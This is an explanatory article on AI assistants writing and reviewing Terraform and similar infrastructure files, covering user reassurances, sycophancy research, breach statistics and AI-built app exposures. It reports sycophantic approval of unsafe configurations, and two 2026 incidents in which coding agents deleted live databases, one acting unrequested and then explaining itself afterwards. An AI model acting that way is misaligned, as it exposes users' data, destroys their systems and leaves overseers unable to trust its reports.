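# How AI assistants write and review infrastructure configurations when the user states they are safe

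## Infrastructure files, misconfigurations and the request for approval

Infrastructure as code (IaC) is the practice of describing servers, networks, storage and permissions in text files that a tool uses to build them. An engineer who wants a new database writes a few lines and runs the tool instead of clicking through a cloud provider's control panel. The method is fast and repeatable. *GENSIAC* (Li, Grella and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Intercontinental Exchange, a large financial company that used IaC to manage 75% of its 20,000 servers and cut the time to set up a development environment from a day or two to 21 minutes.

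Mistakes in an infrastructure file take effect as quickly as correct settings. A misconfiguration is a setting that works as written but exposes data, grants excess access or removes a protection. It usually causes no error message. For example, a database may start normally and accept connections from its application, but also accept them from strangers. Some of the largest data leaks in cloud computing began with a misconfiguration.

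Engineers now give part of this work to AI assistants, which are chat and coding tools built on large language models. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to. An engineer may ask the assistant to write a file, or to check one before it goes live, and may add a reassurance such as "this is internal only". The assistant can approve an unsafe file if it treats the reassurance as fact, or delay a safe one if it ignores what the engineer said.

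### From file to live system

Terraform, made by HashiCorp, is one of the most common IaC tools. Its language is declarative, which means the engineer describes the desired end state and Terraform works out the steps, as HashiCorp explains in *What is Infrastructure as Code with Terraform?*. Terraform keeps a record of what it has built, called a state file. Before it changes anything, it compares the engineer's files with that record and with the live system, then produces a Terraform plan, the list of changes it will make.

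When an engineer works alone, the last safeguard is a prompt where they type "yes". HashiCorp's *Core Terraform Workflow Overview* describes the steps that teams add. An engineer edits a separate copy of the files (a branch), then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the edits into the shared version. Colleagues read the proposed lines next to a provisional plan, ask questions, and approve or refuse. After the merge, Terraform produces a final plan and applies the changes once somebody confirms it.

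The final plan can differ from the one the reviewers read, because another change may have been merged first or somebody may have changed the live system by hand. HashiCorp therefore advises teams to review the plan again after the merge. An approval covers a particular set of changes at a particular moment, so it may not apply when somebody later cites it as a reason to accept a file without further review.

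Many of the settings that reviewers worry about belong to three kinds of cloud resource. A storage bucket is a container for files, which its owner can keep private or open to the public. An access role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on, and a carelessly written one allows far more than the job needs. A security group is a cloud firewall whose rules use source address, port and protocol to determine which traffic may reach a resource.

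Security group rules give source addresses as ranges. In 10.0.0.0/16, the number after the slash means the first 16 of an address's 32 bits are fixed, which leaves 2^16, or 65,536, addresses. In 0.0.0.0/0, no bits are fixed, so the range covers all 2^32 addresses, about 4.3 billion. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud platform, warns that a rule with this range allows connections from any address over the protocol specified in the rule.

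### A public database and a reassuring message

Suppose an engineer pastes the following Terraform excerpt into an AI assistant.

```hcl
resource "aws_security_group" "orders_db" {
  name   = "orders-db"
  vpc_id = var.vpc_id

  ingress {
    from_port   = 5432
    to_port     = 5432
    protocol    = "tcp"
    cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
  }
}

resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
  identifier             = "orders"
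  engine                 = "postgres"
  instance_class         = "db.t3.micro"
  allocated_storage      = 20
  username               = "orders_admin"
  password               = var.db_password
  db_subnet_group_name   = var.db_subnet_group
  vpc_security_group_ids = [aws_security_group.orders_db.id]
  publicly_accessible    = true
}
```

The engineer adds: "This is only our internal test network and security has signed off. Please confirm it is fine to merge."

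The first block creates a security group. `name` labels it, and `vpc_id` places it in a virtual private cloud (VPC), an isolated network inside AWS. `ingress` defines a rule for incoming traffic. `from_port` and `to_port` set the range of ports the rule covers, which here is only 5432, the default port for PostgreSQL. `protocol` sets the transport protocol to TCP, which database clients use. `cidr_blocks` lists the permitted source addresses, and here it permits all of them.

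The second block creates the database. `identifier` names it, `engine` selects PostgreSQL, and the next two lines set the size of the machine and 20 gigabytes of disk. `username` and `password` are the administrator's credentials. `var.db_password` stands for a value that somebody supplies when running Terraform, so the password stays out of the file. However, HashiCorp's tutorial *Manage AWS RDS instances* notes that Terraform still stores it in plain text in the state file. `db_subnet_group_name` selects the subnets, or segments of the VPC, where the database can run. `vpc_security_group_ids` attaches the firewall from the first block.

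The last line, `publicly_accessible = true`, gives the database a public IP address in addition to its private one. As AWS explains in *Working with a DB instance in a VPC*, the database can be reached from the internet only if the security group also permits the traffic and the subnets have an internet gateway, the component that links a VPC to the outside. The security group in the excerpt permits the traffic, but the subnets are set by a variable, so the excerpt doesn't show whether they have a gateway. A careful reviewer can therefore conclude that the file is written to open the database to the whole internet, but cannot prove from the file alone that strangers can reach it.

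A scanner, a program that tests configuration files against a fixed list of rules, works without that proof. The scanner KICS has a rule for this setting, *RDS DB Instance Publicly Accessible*, and rates each violation Critical. Its documentation includes sample files that should fail, one of which is tagged `Environment = "dev"`. The rule still reports a finding because it tests only the value of `publicly_accessible`. Other rules would miss the example's firewall. Tenable's *Ensure no security groups allow ingress from 0.0.0.0/0* covers only ports for administering servers remotely, and 5432 is a database port. Organisations can also write their own rules as programs that automatically accept or reject a configuration, a practice called policy-as-code.

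### Four kinds of user-stated assumption

The engineer's message contains user-stated assumptions, which are claims about the setting or its surroundings that the user offers as a reason to accept a configuration and that the file alone may not confirm. People made such claims to each other long before they made them to AI. In *Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2019) reported security smells, recurring patterns that signal a likely weakness, to the scripts' maintainers. One maintainer answered that a hard-coded password belonged to an integration test and so "should be no issue". The researchers cautioned against relying on such assumptions, but the maintainer may well have been right about that password.

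Claims about the surroundings, such as "internal only", concern who can reach the resource. Such a claim can be true if the VPC's subnets have no route to an internet gateway. A rule that opens port 5432 to 0.0.0.0/0 then admits only machines inside the VPC or on networks linked to it, so an engineer could reasonably accept the rule even though a scanner would flag it. In the running example, the claim fits the file badly because an internal database doesn't need a public address. The claim also does little to justify the wide range. If every client is inside a network that uses 10.0.0.0/16, the engineer can narrow the rule to that range without cutting anyone off.

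Claims about time, such as "temporary", imply that the exposure will end. HashiCorp's tutorial has the reader create a PostgreSQL database with `publicly_accessible = true`, "for simplicity", and tells the reader to keep the default of `false` in production. The exposure does end there, because the last step destroys everything the reader has built. Without such a step, a user may intend to end the exposure but never do so. Firouzi and colleagues, summarising earlier studies of IaC files, report that some security smells stayed in place for up to 98 months.

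A user who writes "already approved" or "security has signed off" is claiming that somebody entitled to accept the risk has accepted it. The claim gives no information about the network. Organisations do grant exceptions, which are recorded decisions to let a configuration break a rule, and a security team may know of protections that don't appear in the file. A genuine exception can make a flagged setting acceptable to the organisation, but it doesn't make the database any harder to reach, and it may cover an earlier version of the change or only one of its two open settings.

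Claims about the content, such as "no real data", concern what an intruder would find. AWS gives them some weight. *Setting up public or private access in Amazon RDS* recommends private access for production workloads and sensitive data, and lists testing and development among the uses of public access, but even then it tells customers to admit only trusted IP addresses. So if the engineer's database holds only invented orders, AWS's advice could excuse `publicly_accessible = true` but would still rule out 0.0.0.0/0. Even an empty database can be useful to an attacker. Datadog's *RDS DB instance publicly accessible*, which describes another scanner rule, mentions exploits of the database engine as well as password guessing, and such exploits can work whatever the tables contain.

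The word "test" does not distinguish between these kinds. A test network can be connected to the internet, run for years and hold a copy of the customer table, though a listener is likely to assume that it is closed and temporary and that its data is fake.

### Writing, reviewing and two ways to be wrong

An assistant can write infrastructure files or review them. When it writes a file, it works from the user's request and chooses every value the user left open. When it reviews one, it receives a finished file and gives a verdict. Researchers test the two jobs separately, and a model's skill at one is poor evidence of its skill at the other.

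Firouzi and colleagues open their paper with a conversation in which a novice developer asked ChatGPT for a script for the IaC tool Ansible. The developer wanted a fixed administrator password, a comment promising to remove it later, and a service bound to 0.0.0.0 so that it would be accessible from anywhere. (Here 0.0.0.0 means "listen on every network interface", which is a different setting from a firewall's 0.0.0.0/0.) ChatGPT wrote the script without a warning. When the developer then asked directly about the script's security, ChatGPT identified some of the problems it had not warned about, but missed two of the six: the default administrator account and the suspicious comments.

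A reviewer can err by accepting an unsafe configuration (a false approval) or rejecting a safe one (a false objection). False objections can easily happen with address ranges. AWS's *Security group rules for different use cases* gives sample rules for a web server that open ports 80 and 443 to 0.0.0.0/0, because a public website has to accept visitors from everywhere. For a database, the same page tells customers to name specific addresses or a specific security group. An assistant that objected to every use of 0.0.0.0/0 would catch the running example but would also reject an ordinary website.

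A single false approval can expose a database. A false objection wastes some of an engineer's time, but frequent ones also give people reason to stop reading the warnings. Neither error rate means much without the other, since an assistant that rejected every file would have no false approvals but would be useless.

Often it is better to explain the problems and ask for missing information than to answer yes or no. The *GENSIAC* paper notes that many security weaknesses in IaC cannot be fixed without more information from the user. For the running example, a good review would advise against merging the file as it stands, point out that the public address and the open range do not fit "internal", propose a narrower range, and ask for the record of the sign-off.

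### Sycophancy

When a user's claim leads an assistant to approve something wrongly, the fault is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to favour what the user appears to believe or want over what the evidence supports. Applied to models, the term describes a pattern in the answers and doesn't imply a motive, although in everyday speech it suggests a flatterer with something to gain.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact definition of sycophancy, with three conditions that must all hold. First, the user gives a cue, which can be an opinion, an assumption stated as fact or an appeal to authority. Second, the model's answer shifts towards the cue. Third, the shift makes the reasoning worse, for instance because the model leaves a doubtful premise unexamined or drops a needed caveat. The engineer's message contains two cues, "internal"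 and "signed off". If the assistant then approves the merge without mentioning the open range, the other two conditions also hold. The paper calls this form of sycophancy premise endorsement, in which the model accepts a flawed assumption and builds on it.

The conditions also mark off cases that look similar:

- If the engineer attaches a routing table showing that the subnets have no path to the internet, and the assistant softens its verdict, it has responded to evidence. That is not sycophancy.
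- If the assistant would have approved the same file with no message attached, the approval is false but the claim did not cause it. The model simply failed to spot the problem.
- If the assistant approves on the engineer's word alone and the network later turns out to be sealed, the answer was sycophantic and happened to be right. The definition does not require a factual error.

To separate sycophancy from a failure to spot the problem, an experimenter has to show a model the same file with and without the user's claim that it is safe, then compare the verdicts. Few studies have done this with infrastructure files. Li, Barry and colleagues wrote a position paper about conversation in general and tried their test on only 48 items, so applying it to Terraform files extends their work.

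Studies of sycophancy also measure several different things under that name. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) counts five main ways of measuring it and notes that none of this research checks whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Rates from different studies may therefore not be comparable. Researchers agree more widely that the tendency exists. The literature review in *PARROT* (2025), which introduces a sycophancy benchmark, describes experiments by Sharma and colleagues in which major assistants gave biased feedback, revised answers when challenged and repeated users' mistakes. Sharma and colleagues traced part of the cause to training on human preferences, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict their choices. They found that this model scores answers higher when they match what the user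 already believes.

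## How misconfigurations lead to breaches and outages

To steal data from an open database, someone has to find the database, get in and reach data worth taking. Each step depends on a different setting, so a user's assurance that the database is "internal only" can be true of one setting and irrelevant to the next.

An exposed database is easy to find. In 2013, researchers at the University of Michigan released ZMap, a program that could test one port on nearly all of the internet's 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses in under 45 minutes from a single machine. Companies such as Shodan and Censys now scan continuously and sell access to the results. If strangers could reach the orders database in the running example, its obscure name would not protect it for long.

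Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the US telecoms company's yearly analysis of security incidents, notes that security researchers are most often the ones who find data stores left open on the internet, and that they try to warn the owners they can identify. Nobody knows how often someone with worse intentions copied the data first.

Owners can be slow to fix misconfigurations. Verizon's team found that third parties, such as an organisation's suppliers, took almost eight months to resolve half of the problems with weak passwords and misconfigured permissions in their cloud accounts.

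### Capital One, 2019

The theft of credit card applications from Capital One, an American bank, is unusually well documented because it led to a criminal trial and a regulator's fine. It involved a firewall, a machine's access to its own credentials, and an access role with too many permissions.

Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, wrote a tool that scanned AWS customers for misconfigured accounts. After a jury convicted her in June 2022, prosecutors said she had used it to take data from more than 30 organisations, including Capital One. Because the tool scanned for misconfigurations across many customers, the bank could be breached without being specifically targeted.

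In the July 2019 criminal complaint, an FBI agent wrote that a firewall misconfiguration had let outside commands reach and run on a server. This was a web application firewall (WAF), which filters requests to a website, not a security group like the one in the running example. The complaint doesn't identify the faulty setting, but security analysts later reconstructed the method as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address the attacker chooses. In this case, the address belonged to the metadata service, which gives a machine in AWS temporary credentials for its access role.

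The metadata service is strictly "internal only" because it answers only requests from the machine itself. Thompson's request came from the machine because the firewall server passed it on. In November 2019, AWS released a second version of the service that requires a session token, which makes this attack much harder. A Terraform file can enforce that version with the setting `http_tokens = "required"`.

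The stolen credentials belonged to the firewall's own role. Thompson used them to list the bank's storage buckets and then to copy their contents. Investigators found a file of hers that listed more than 700 buckets or folders. According to the complaint, Capital One told the FBI that this role did not list buckets in the ordinary course of business, which suggests it held permissions its job didn't need. In Terraform, a grant of that kind could look like this:

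```hcl
data "aws_iam_policy_document" "waf" {
  statement {
    actions   = ["s3:ListAllMyBuckets", "s3:GetObject"]
    resources = ["*"]
  }
}
```

The first action lists every bucket in the account and the second reads files. The asterisk applies both actions to every resource, so the role can read any file that no other rule protects. If the firewall only needed to read its own settings, an engineer could drop the first action and replace the asterisk with the address of one bucket. An intruder with the firewall's credentials could then read the firewall's settings but not the credit card applications.

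Capital One said that it encrypted its data as standard practice, but that the intruder's access also allowed decryption. The theft affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, and included about 140,000 US Social Security numbers. It took place in March 2019. The bank learned of it in July, when a stranger emailed to say that its data appeared to be on the code-sharing site GitHub. In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, fined Capital One $80 million. The regulator faulted the bank for moving to the cloud without first setting up an effective way to assess the risks, and for not correcting the problems in time.

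Excess permissions matter well beyond this case. Verizon's team examined the defences recommended against 157 catalogued techniques for stealing credentials or gaining higher permissions. Tighter privileges help against about 65% of the techniques, safer configurations against 33% and software patches against only about 10%. These are shares of catalogued techniques, not of real attacks, and attackers use some techniques far more than others.

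### How many breaches begin this way

No one figure answers this question. Three large companies published relevant data in 2026, and each of them counted something different.

Verizon has the largest collection of incidents, contributed by almost a hundred organisations, including police forces, insurers and security firms. Its incidents from November 2024 to October 2025 include 22,624 breaches, which Verizon defines as incidents where an unauthorised party is confirmed to have received data. It assigns 1,750 of these breaches, or 7.7%, to a group called Miscellaneous Errors. The three most common errors in that group are misconfiguration, sending data to the wrong person, and losing a device or document, so misconfiguration accounts for only part of the 7.7%. Verizon uses "misconfiguration" to mean putting a data store on the internet without suitable access controls.

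In the second half of 2025, attackers got in through misconfigurations in 21.0% of intrusions into customers' systems on Google Cloud, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026). Google draws this figure from a subset of the activity it observed and doesn't give the number of cases. The report also covers cases from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, which investigates intrusions on any provider's cloud. Misconfiguration was the way in for 7% of Mandiant's cases involving cloud platforms or online software services in the same period. These misconfigurations included code repositories with the wrong settings and poorly secured interfaces that exposed credentials.

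IBM's yearly study of breach costs uses data that the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collects from breached organisations. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million across 602 organisations. Underhill (2026), in *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, lists the study's broad causes as malicious attacks (55%), human error (23%) and IT failures (22%). A misconfiguration could fall under any of the three. For example, an analyst might class it as human error because an engineer made it, or as a malicious attack because an intruder used it.

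IBM's study gives a figure for cloud misconfiguration only for attacks on AI models and applications. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) lists it as a root cause in 27% of those breaches. About one in five of the 602 organisations reported such a breach, so the 27% represents roughly 30 organisations. It does not measure the share of all breaches caused by cloud misconfiguration.

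| Collected by | Cases in the denominator | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon and contributors | 22,624 confirmed breaches of all kinds | All accidental errors, including misconfiguration | 7.7% |
| Google Cloud | Intrusions on Google's own cloud (number not given) | Misconfiguration as the way in | 21.0% |
| Mandiant, for Google Cloud | Its cases on any cloud or online software service (number not given) | Misconfiguration as the way in | 7% |
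| Ponemon Institute, for IBM | Breaches of AI models or applications (roughly 120 organisations) | Cloud misconfiguration as a root cause | 27% |

### Why the shares differ

Verizon and Google Cloud disagree about which cases count as misconfiguration. Verizon's *Miscellaneous Errors*, a chapter from an earlier edition, explains that if criminals find an open data store and steal from it, the case may be recorded as hacking instead of error. Google Cloud, by contrast, counts a misconfiguration only if an intruder used it to get in. Their categories may therefore have few cases in common, despite sharing a name.

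Verizon's most quoted finding this year is that in 31% of breaches, attackers got in by exploiting software vulnerabilities. That figure excludes breaches caused by error, so it cannot show whether vulnerabilities matter more than misconfigurations.

Many breaches also have more than one cause, but a chart of entry routes counts each breach under only one. Google Cloud reports that attackers succeeded against "unpatched applications and permissive user-defined firewall rules". If an intruder exploits an old flaw in a program that a 0.0.0.0/0 rule has opened to the internet, an analyst could reasonably blame either the program or the rule, and that choice changes the percentage of breaches attributed to each.

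The two Google figures come from different groups of victims. Mandiant's clients pay for specialist investigators, and its cases include online software services such as Salesforce, where an intruder usually needs only a working login. Intruders used stolen or abused identities to get in in 83% of those cases. A small firm that leaves a test server open probably won't hire Mandiant, but the server can still appear in Google Cloud's records.

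IBM's study leaves out the largest leaks. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the breaches in the study ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records. Capital One lost data on about 900 times as many people as there were records in the largest of those breaches.

Trends in these shares are just as hard to interpret. On Google's cloud, misconfiguration fell from 29.4% of intrusions in the first half of 2025 to 21.0% in the second. Google Cloud suggests that automatic protections are making configuration mistakes harder to exploit, but the share would also have fallen this much if the number of such intrusions had stayed constant while the total grew by 40%. Attacks on unpatched software surged in those months, and outsiders can't tell the two explanations apart without case numbers.

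Verizon's figures have the same problem. Its *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) shows errors falling from 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition to 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026. Yet the main report states that errors caused breaches slightly more often than the year before. Both can be true if the number of breaches caused by errors rose but the total number of breaches rose faster. The earlier chapter lists other possible reasons for a decline in misconfiguration, including safer default settings and researchers spending less time looking for open systems. Of these two, only safer default settings would mean that customers' data was safer.

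The categories in breach studies also change over time. IBM said in a press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP (2025) that cloud misconfiguration was not yet a category in its 2015 study. Cloud misconfiguration could therefore have happened without appearing in the older tables.

These percentages don't measure the chance that a particular mistake will lead to a breach. In an appendix to the Verizon report, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue points out that a case enters the data only if the attack succeeded, somebody noticed it and a contributor could supply the details. To estimate the risk of leaving a database open to 0.0.0.0/0, researchers would also need to count the open databases that nobody breached.

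### The forecast that customers are to blame

Articles about cloud security often cite a far higher figure. In 2019 the research firm Gartner predicted that 99% of cloud security failures through 2025 would be the customer's fault. It had earlier predicted 95% through 2020. Both figures were planning assumptions for executives and were not based on a set of incidents, so citing the 99% as a finding is a mistake.

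Fault would also be hard to measure. Cloud contracts make the provider responsible for protecting its data centres and core services, and the customer responsible for settings, passwords and installed software. A count based on these contracts would therefore attribute close to 100% of misconfigurations to customers, even when a setting was confusing or its default was unsafe.

It is debatable whether the Capital One breach was entirely the customer's fault, which complicates counting it in statistics on who causes breaches. The bank misconfigured its firewall and gave a role too many permissions. But in October 2019, US senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon, arguing that it knew about this kind of attack and that competitors had already protected their metadata services against it. AWS released a more secure version of its own metadata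 service the following month.

### Exposures in AI-written applications

The published breach figures also don't show whether an AI assistant wrote or approved the setting involved, or whether the developer told the assistant that the system was only a test. Verizon, for example, reports that developers, system administrators and ordinary users make most of the errors it records, but doesn't report these details. The best evidence of AI involvement comes from people who found exposed applications and published their findings. These reports concern database access rules in AI-built web applications, not Terraform files, but the mistake is much the same.

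Many of the applications use Supabase, a service that hosts PostgreSQL databases. In a traditional website, a server stands between the visitor's browser and the database and decides what each visitor may see. With Supabase, the browser can query the database directly, using a key that anyone can read in the page's code. This is safe only if the database itself checks each request, through a feature called row-level security. For the table of orders from the running example, a developer could set it up like this:

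```sql
alter table orders enable row level security;

create policy "customers read their own orders"
on orders for select
using (auth.uid() = customer_id);
```

The first command turns on row-level security. Until a policy is added, requests made with the public key return no rows. The second command adds a policy that lets logged-in users read a row only if their user ID matches its `customer_id`. If the developer leaves out both commands, anyone with the public key may be able to read the whole table. The application looks the same to its customers either way, so ordinary testing won't reveal the mistake. A careless policy can be just as bad. For example, `using (true)` lets every visitor read every row, but a check that row-level security is enabled would still pass.

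In 2025 the engineer Matt Palmer scanned 1,645 projects made with Lovable, a service that builds websites from written requests, for inadequately protected database tables. His public report on the flaw, registered as CVE-2025-48757, said that 170 of the projects, about 10%, had at least one such table. The exposed data included personal details and keys for other services. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, but he published his method so others could check the result. The projects came from Lovable's public showcase, so the 10% may not hold for all applications built with the service.

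Lovable disputed the entry in the vulnerability register, arguing that each customer is responsible for protecting the data in their own application. Cloud providers divide responsibility the same way, but Lovable's customers may have chosen the service because they couldn't write an access rule themselves.

A larger exposure followed in early 2026 at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, had said publicly that AI wrote all of its code. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found the Supabase key in the site's code and discovered that the database had no row-level security. They reported that they could read private messages, 35,000 email addresses and about 1.5 million access tokens belonging to agents, and that they could also change posts. Wiz told Moltbook, which fixed the vulnerability within hours.

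In both cases, AI tools built applications that were later found exposed. The reports don't establish that AI made the error more likely, because neither Palmer nor Wiz scanned a matching group of applications written by people. Making that comparison would require controlled experiments on what models write by default. The reports also don't include the conversations with the AI tools, so readers can't tell whether the builders had called their projects prototypes or whether a tool had warned them.

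### Outages caused by agents

An agent, an AI system that runs commands itself, can act on a wrong assumption before anyone reads it, whereas an assistant that only gives advice can cause damage only if a person follows the advice. Two incidents in 2026 resulted in deleted databases rather than leaked ones.

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, gave a coding agent a routine task. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the agent deleted the company's database in nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage. Crane published his own account on X, and Mallett quotes him as saying three months of reservations were gone. Mallett also reports that the company recovered its data two days later, so the lasting loss appears to have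 been smaller than Crane first feared.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything and that it had acted alone to "fix" a credential mismatch. Crane could check the first claim against his own instructions. The second is weaker evidence, because a language model asked to explain an earlier action produces a plausible account from the conversation, and that account may not match what led to the command. The passages Mallett quotes are about permission, so they support the charge that the deletion was unrequested but don't settle whether the agent mistook the live database for something else.

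The main dispute is over who was responsible. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Crane blamed Cursor and Claude, among others. Its title, which means "It's entirely this guy's fault", reflects the many commenters who blamed Crane. The two positions are compatible, because an agent can take a step that nobody requested and a company can have given it the access to do so.

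A case from July 2026 shows the confusion between test and production more clearly. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live Supabase database of a personal website and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure without asking.

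The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. It ran `prisma migrate diff` with the live database's address as the `--shadow-database-url`. A shadow database is a scratch copy, which Prisma empties before replaying the project's recorded changes to see what structure they produce. Prisma therefore emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from an outdated history of changes. All 22 tables lost their contents, including users and reviews, and two tables disappeared because the outdated history didn't include them.

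The agent then stopped, checked for damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer recovered most of the data from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild part of the site.

Antipov wrote in the headline that Claude mistook the live environment for a test one. The command is consistent with that, but the agent may instead have known that the address belonged to the live database and misunderstood what Prisma does to a shadow database. A label such as "production" on the database might have prevented the first mistake but not the second, while an account without permission to delete tables would have kept either mistake from deleting them.

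Neither news report mentions a user telling the agent that the database was disposable. If the agent mistook the live database for a scratch copy, the false assumption was its own, and a reviewer who checked only the developer's statements would not have caught it. Comparing the address in the command with the live database's address would have revealed the problem before Prisma ran.

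## What models write when the request does not mention security

When an engineer asks an assistant for "a PostgreSQL database for our orders" without specifying whether to encrypt the disk, how long to keep backups or who may connect, the model has to choose those settings or leave them out. An insecure default is an unsafe setting the model chooses, or a protection it omits, when the request does not mention security.

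Like other misconfigurations, an omitted protection usually causes no error message. The Terraform excerpt in the first section opens the orders database to the internet, but it also lacks these three lines:

```hcl
  storage_encrypted       = true
  backup_retention_period = 7
  deletion_protection     = true
```

The first line encrypts the database's disk, the second keeps automatic backups for seven days, and the third prevents anyone from deleting the database until somebody turns the setting off. The database runs without any of them, and missing backups cause no trouble until somebody needs to restore data. Testing the application won't reveal an unencrypted disk either, because AWS would decrypt the data before the application received it anyway.

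### Files that deploy and still break the rules

*Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes DPIaC-Eval, a benchmark that tests whether AI-written files deploy. It has 153 requests for CloudFormation, AWS's IaC tool for its own cloud. Six models wrote the files, and the researchers tried to deploy them in an otherwise empty AWS account. When an attempt failed, the model received the error message and tried again.

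Claude 3.5 produced a deployable file for 95.5% of the requests within 15 attempts. The researchers then ran the scanner Checkov on the files that deployed, and only 6.7% of Claude 3.5's files passed every rule that applied to them. Missing protections don't stop a deployment, so they didn't appear in the error messages.

Averaged over the six models, the files passed 75.3% of the individual checks, but only 8.4% of the files passed all the checks that applied. Both figures can describe the same files. If nine rules apply to a file and it has a 75% chance of passing each, its chance of passing all nine is 0.75^9, or about 7.5%. (This assumes that the checks are independent, which real ones are not.)

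Neither figure measures how dangerous the violations are. Of the ten rules that the files broke most often, Checkov's makers rate seven as low severity, two as informational, and one, which requires encryption for a messaging service, as medium. One of the low-severity rules forbids opening port 80 to 0.0.0.0/0, although a public website needs this access. However, 7 of the 70 different rules that the files broke are rated high severity.

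Hase, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code*, found a similar mix in Terraform files. The team, from Mitsubishi Electric and its American laboratory MERL, gave 11 models the 458 requests in IaC-Eval, an older benchmark. Each request came with three worked examples, and models had up to five attempts to produce a valid file. Checkov typically reported 5 to 15 violations per file. About 70% were low or informational in severity, and none were critical.

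Files with more resources had more violations, so a model's violation count can rise simply because it writes more infrastructure. Hase and colleagues still advise developers to fix violations before deploying a file, even for testing, because public clouds typically don't offer isolated test environments.

### One added sentence

The most direct test of defaults is *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), from Vanta, a company that sells compliance software. Vanta's researchers gave four tasks to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. One was a Terraform module for a database on Amazon RDS, and another was a Python tool that stores files in an Amazon S3 bucket. The other two were ordinary application code: a login service, and an upload handler that also stores names and email addresses.

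Each model did each task twice, once for each version of the request, for a total of 24 outputs. The neutral version described only the task. The other added a sentence stating that the data was sensitive and the work was subject to SOC 2, a standard auditors use to judge how service companies protect their customers' data. The added sentence didn't name any particular protection.

SOC 2 sets goals and lets each company choose the technical measures to meet them, so the researchers had to write their own rubric of 12 to 15 yes-or-no items per task. Code that scores 100% has every protection on their list but might still fail an audit.

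| Task | Neutral request | With the SOC 2 sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Login service | 79–86% | 86–89% |
| RDS database in Terraform | 77–88% | 100% |
| Upload handler with personal data | 50–75% | 92–100% |
| S3 storage tool in Python | 47–50% | 87–100% |

Across the three models, scores ranged from 47% to 88% with the neutral request and from 86% to 100% with the extra sentence. Vanta reports a gain of 23 to 50 percentage points, but scores for the login service rose by only 3 or 4 points, and Opus 5's score for the database file rose by 12.

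In the database task, the sentence prompted the models to add a customer-controlled encryption key, a rule requiring clients to use encrypted connections, and logins based on AWS access roles. Evidently, the models could write these settings but had left them out because nobody asked for them. But one general sentence didn't prompt them to add every security feature. For instance, no login service in the study supported a second login factor, so an engineer who wants that has to ask for it specifically.

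Omissions were far more common than openly dangerous code. Vanta's researchers first searched 16 outputs for four kinds of insecure code, such as passwords written in the file, and found none. After reading the outputs, they added five more kinds, searched the same files again and found three defects, all in upload handlers written from neutral requests. One handler exposed a debugging console that let strangers run commands on the server. Two let anyone download other people's documents, and one of those also listed every stored name and email address. A finding of "no insecure code" therefore depends heavily on which kinds the researchers searched for.

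The only insecure construction found in a database file concerned backups. None of the models wrote a configuration that opened the database to the internet, as the one in the running example does.

Each score in the study comes from a single output, and the same model could write something different on the next attempt. The larger gains, of three to seven rubric items, are probably too big to be chance, but a difference of one or two items means little. The models also worked in empty folders. The researchers suggest that a model may assume that an empty folder is for a demonstration, and that it might copy good practices from the surrounding code in a mature project.

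Vanta also has a commercial interest in the result. With the paper, it released an instruction file for coding assistants, generated from a set of SOC 2 controls, but it had not yet tested whether the file works. Vanta did publish the requests, rubrics, outputs and scores, so others can regrade the outputs.

The SOC 2 sentence is itself a claim about the environment, and the models wrote much more protective code in response to it. A claim such as "this is only a test" might have the opposite effect, but the researchers didn't try one.

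### Why some protections appear without a request

Before generating the database files, the researchers recorded a prediction that models would do well on secure login code, because public code is full of it, but poorly on infrastructure security. They expected the database file to score between 40% and 60%. The two older models both scored 77%, about 30 points higher than on the Python storage tool, although both tasks involve setting up cloud storage for data.

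According to the researchers, models include a protection when it is usually part of that kind of code. Nearly every example of a login service hashes its passwords, storing a scrambled version that is hard to reverse, and the models did the same without being asked. In Terraform, `storage_encrypted` is listed among the settings of a database resource, along with the engine and disk size, so a model that fills in the resource is likely to fill in that setting too.

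The Python tool is different. Two calls are enough to complete the task:

```python
s3.create_bucket(Bucket="orders-exports")
s3.upload_file("orders.csv", "orders-exports", "orders.csv")
```

The first call creates a bucket and the second puts a file in it. A developer has to add separate calls to harden the bucket, such as calls to block public access or keep old versions of files. The upload succeeds without them, and the models mostly left them out.

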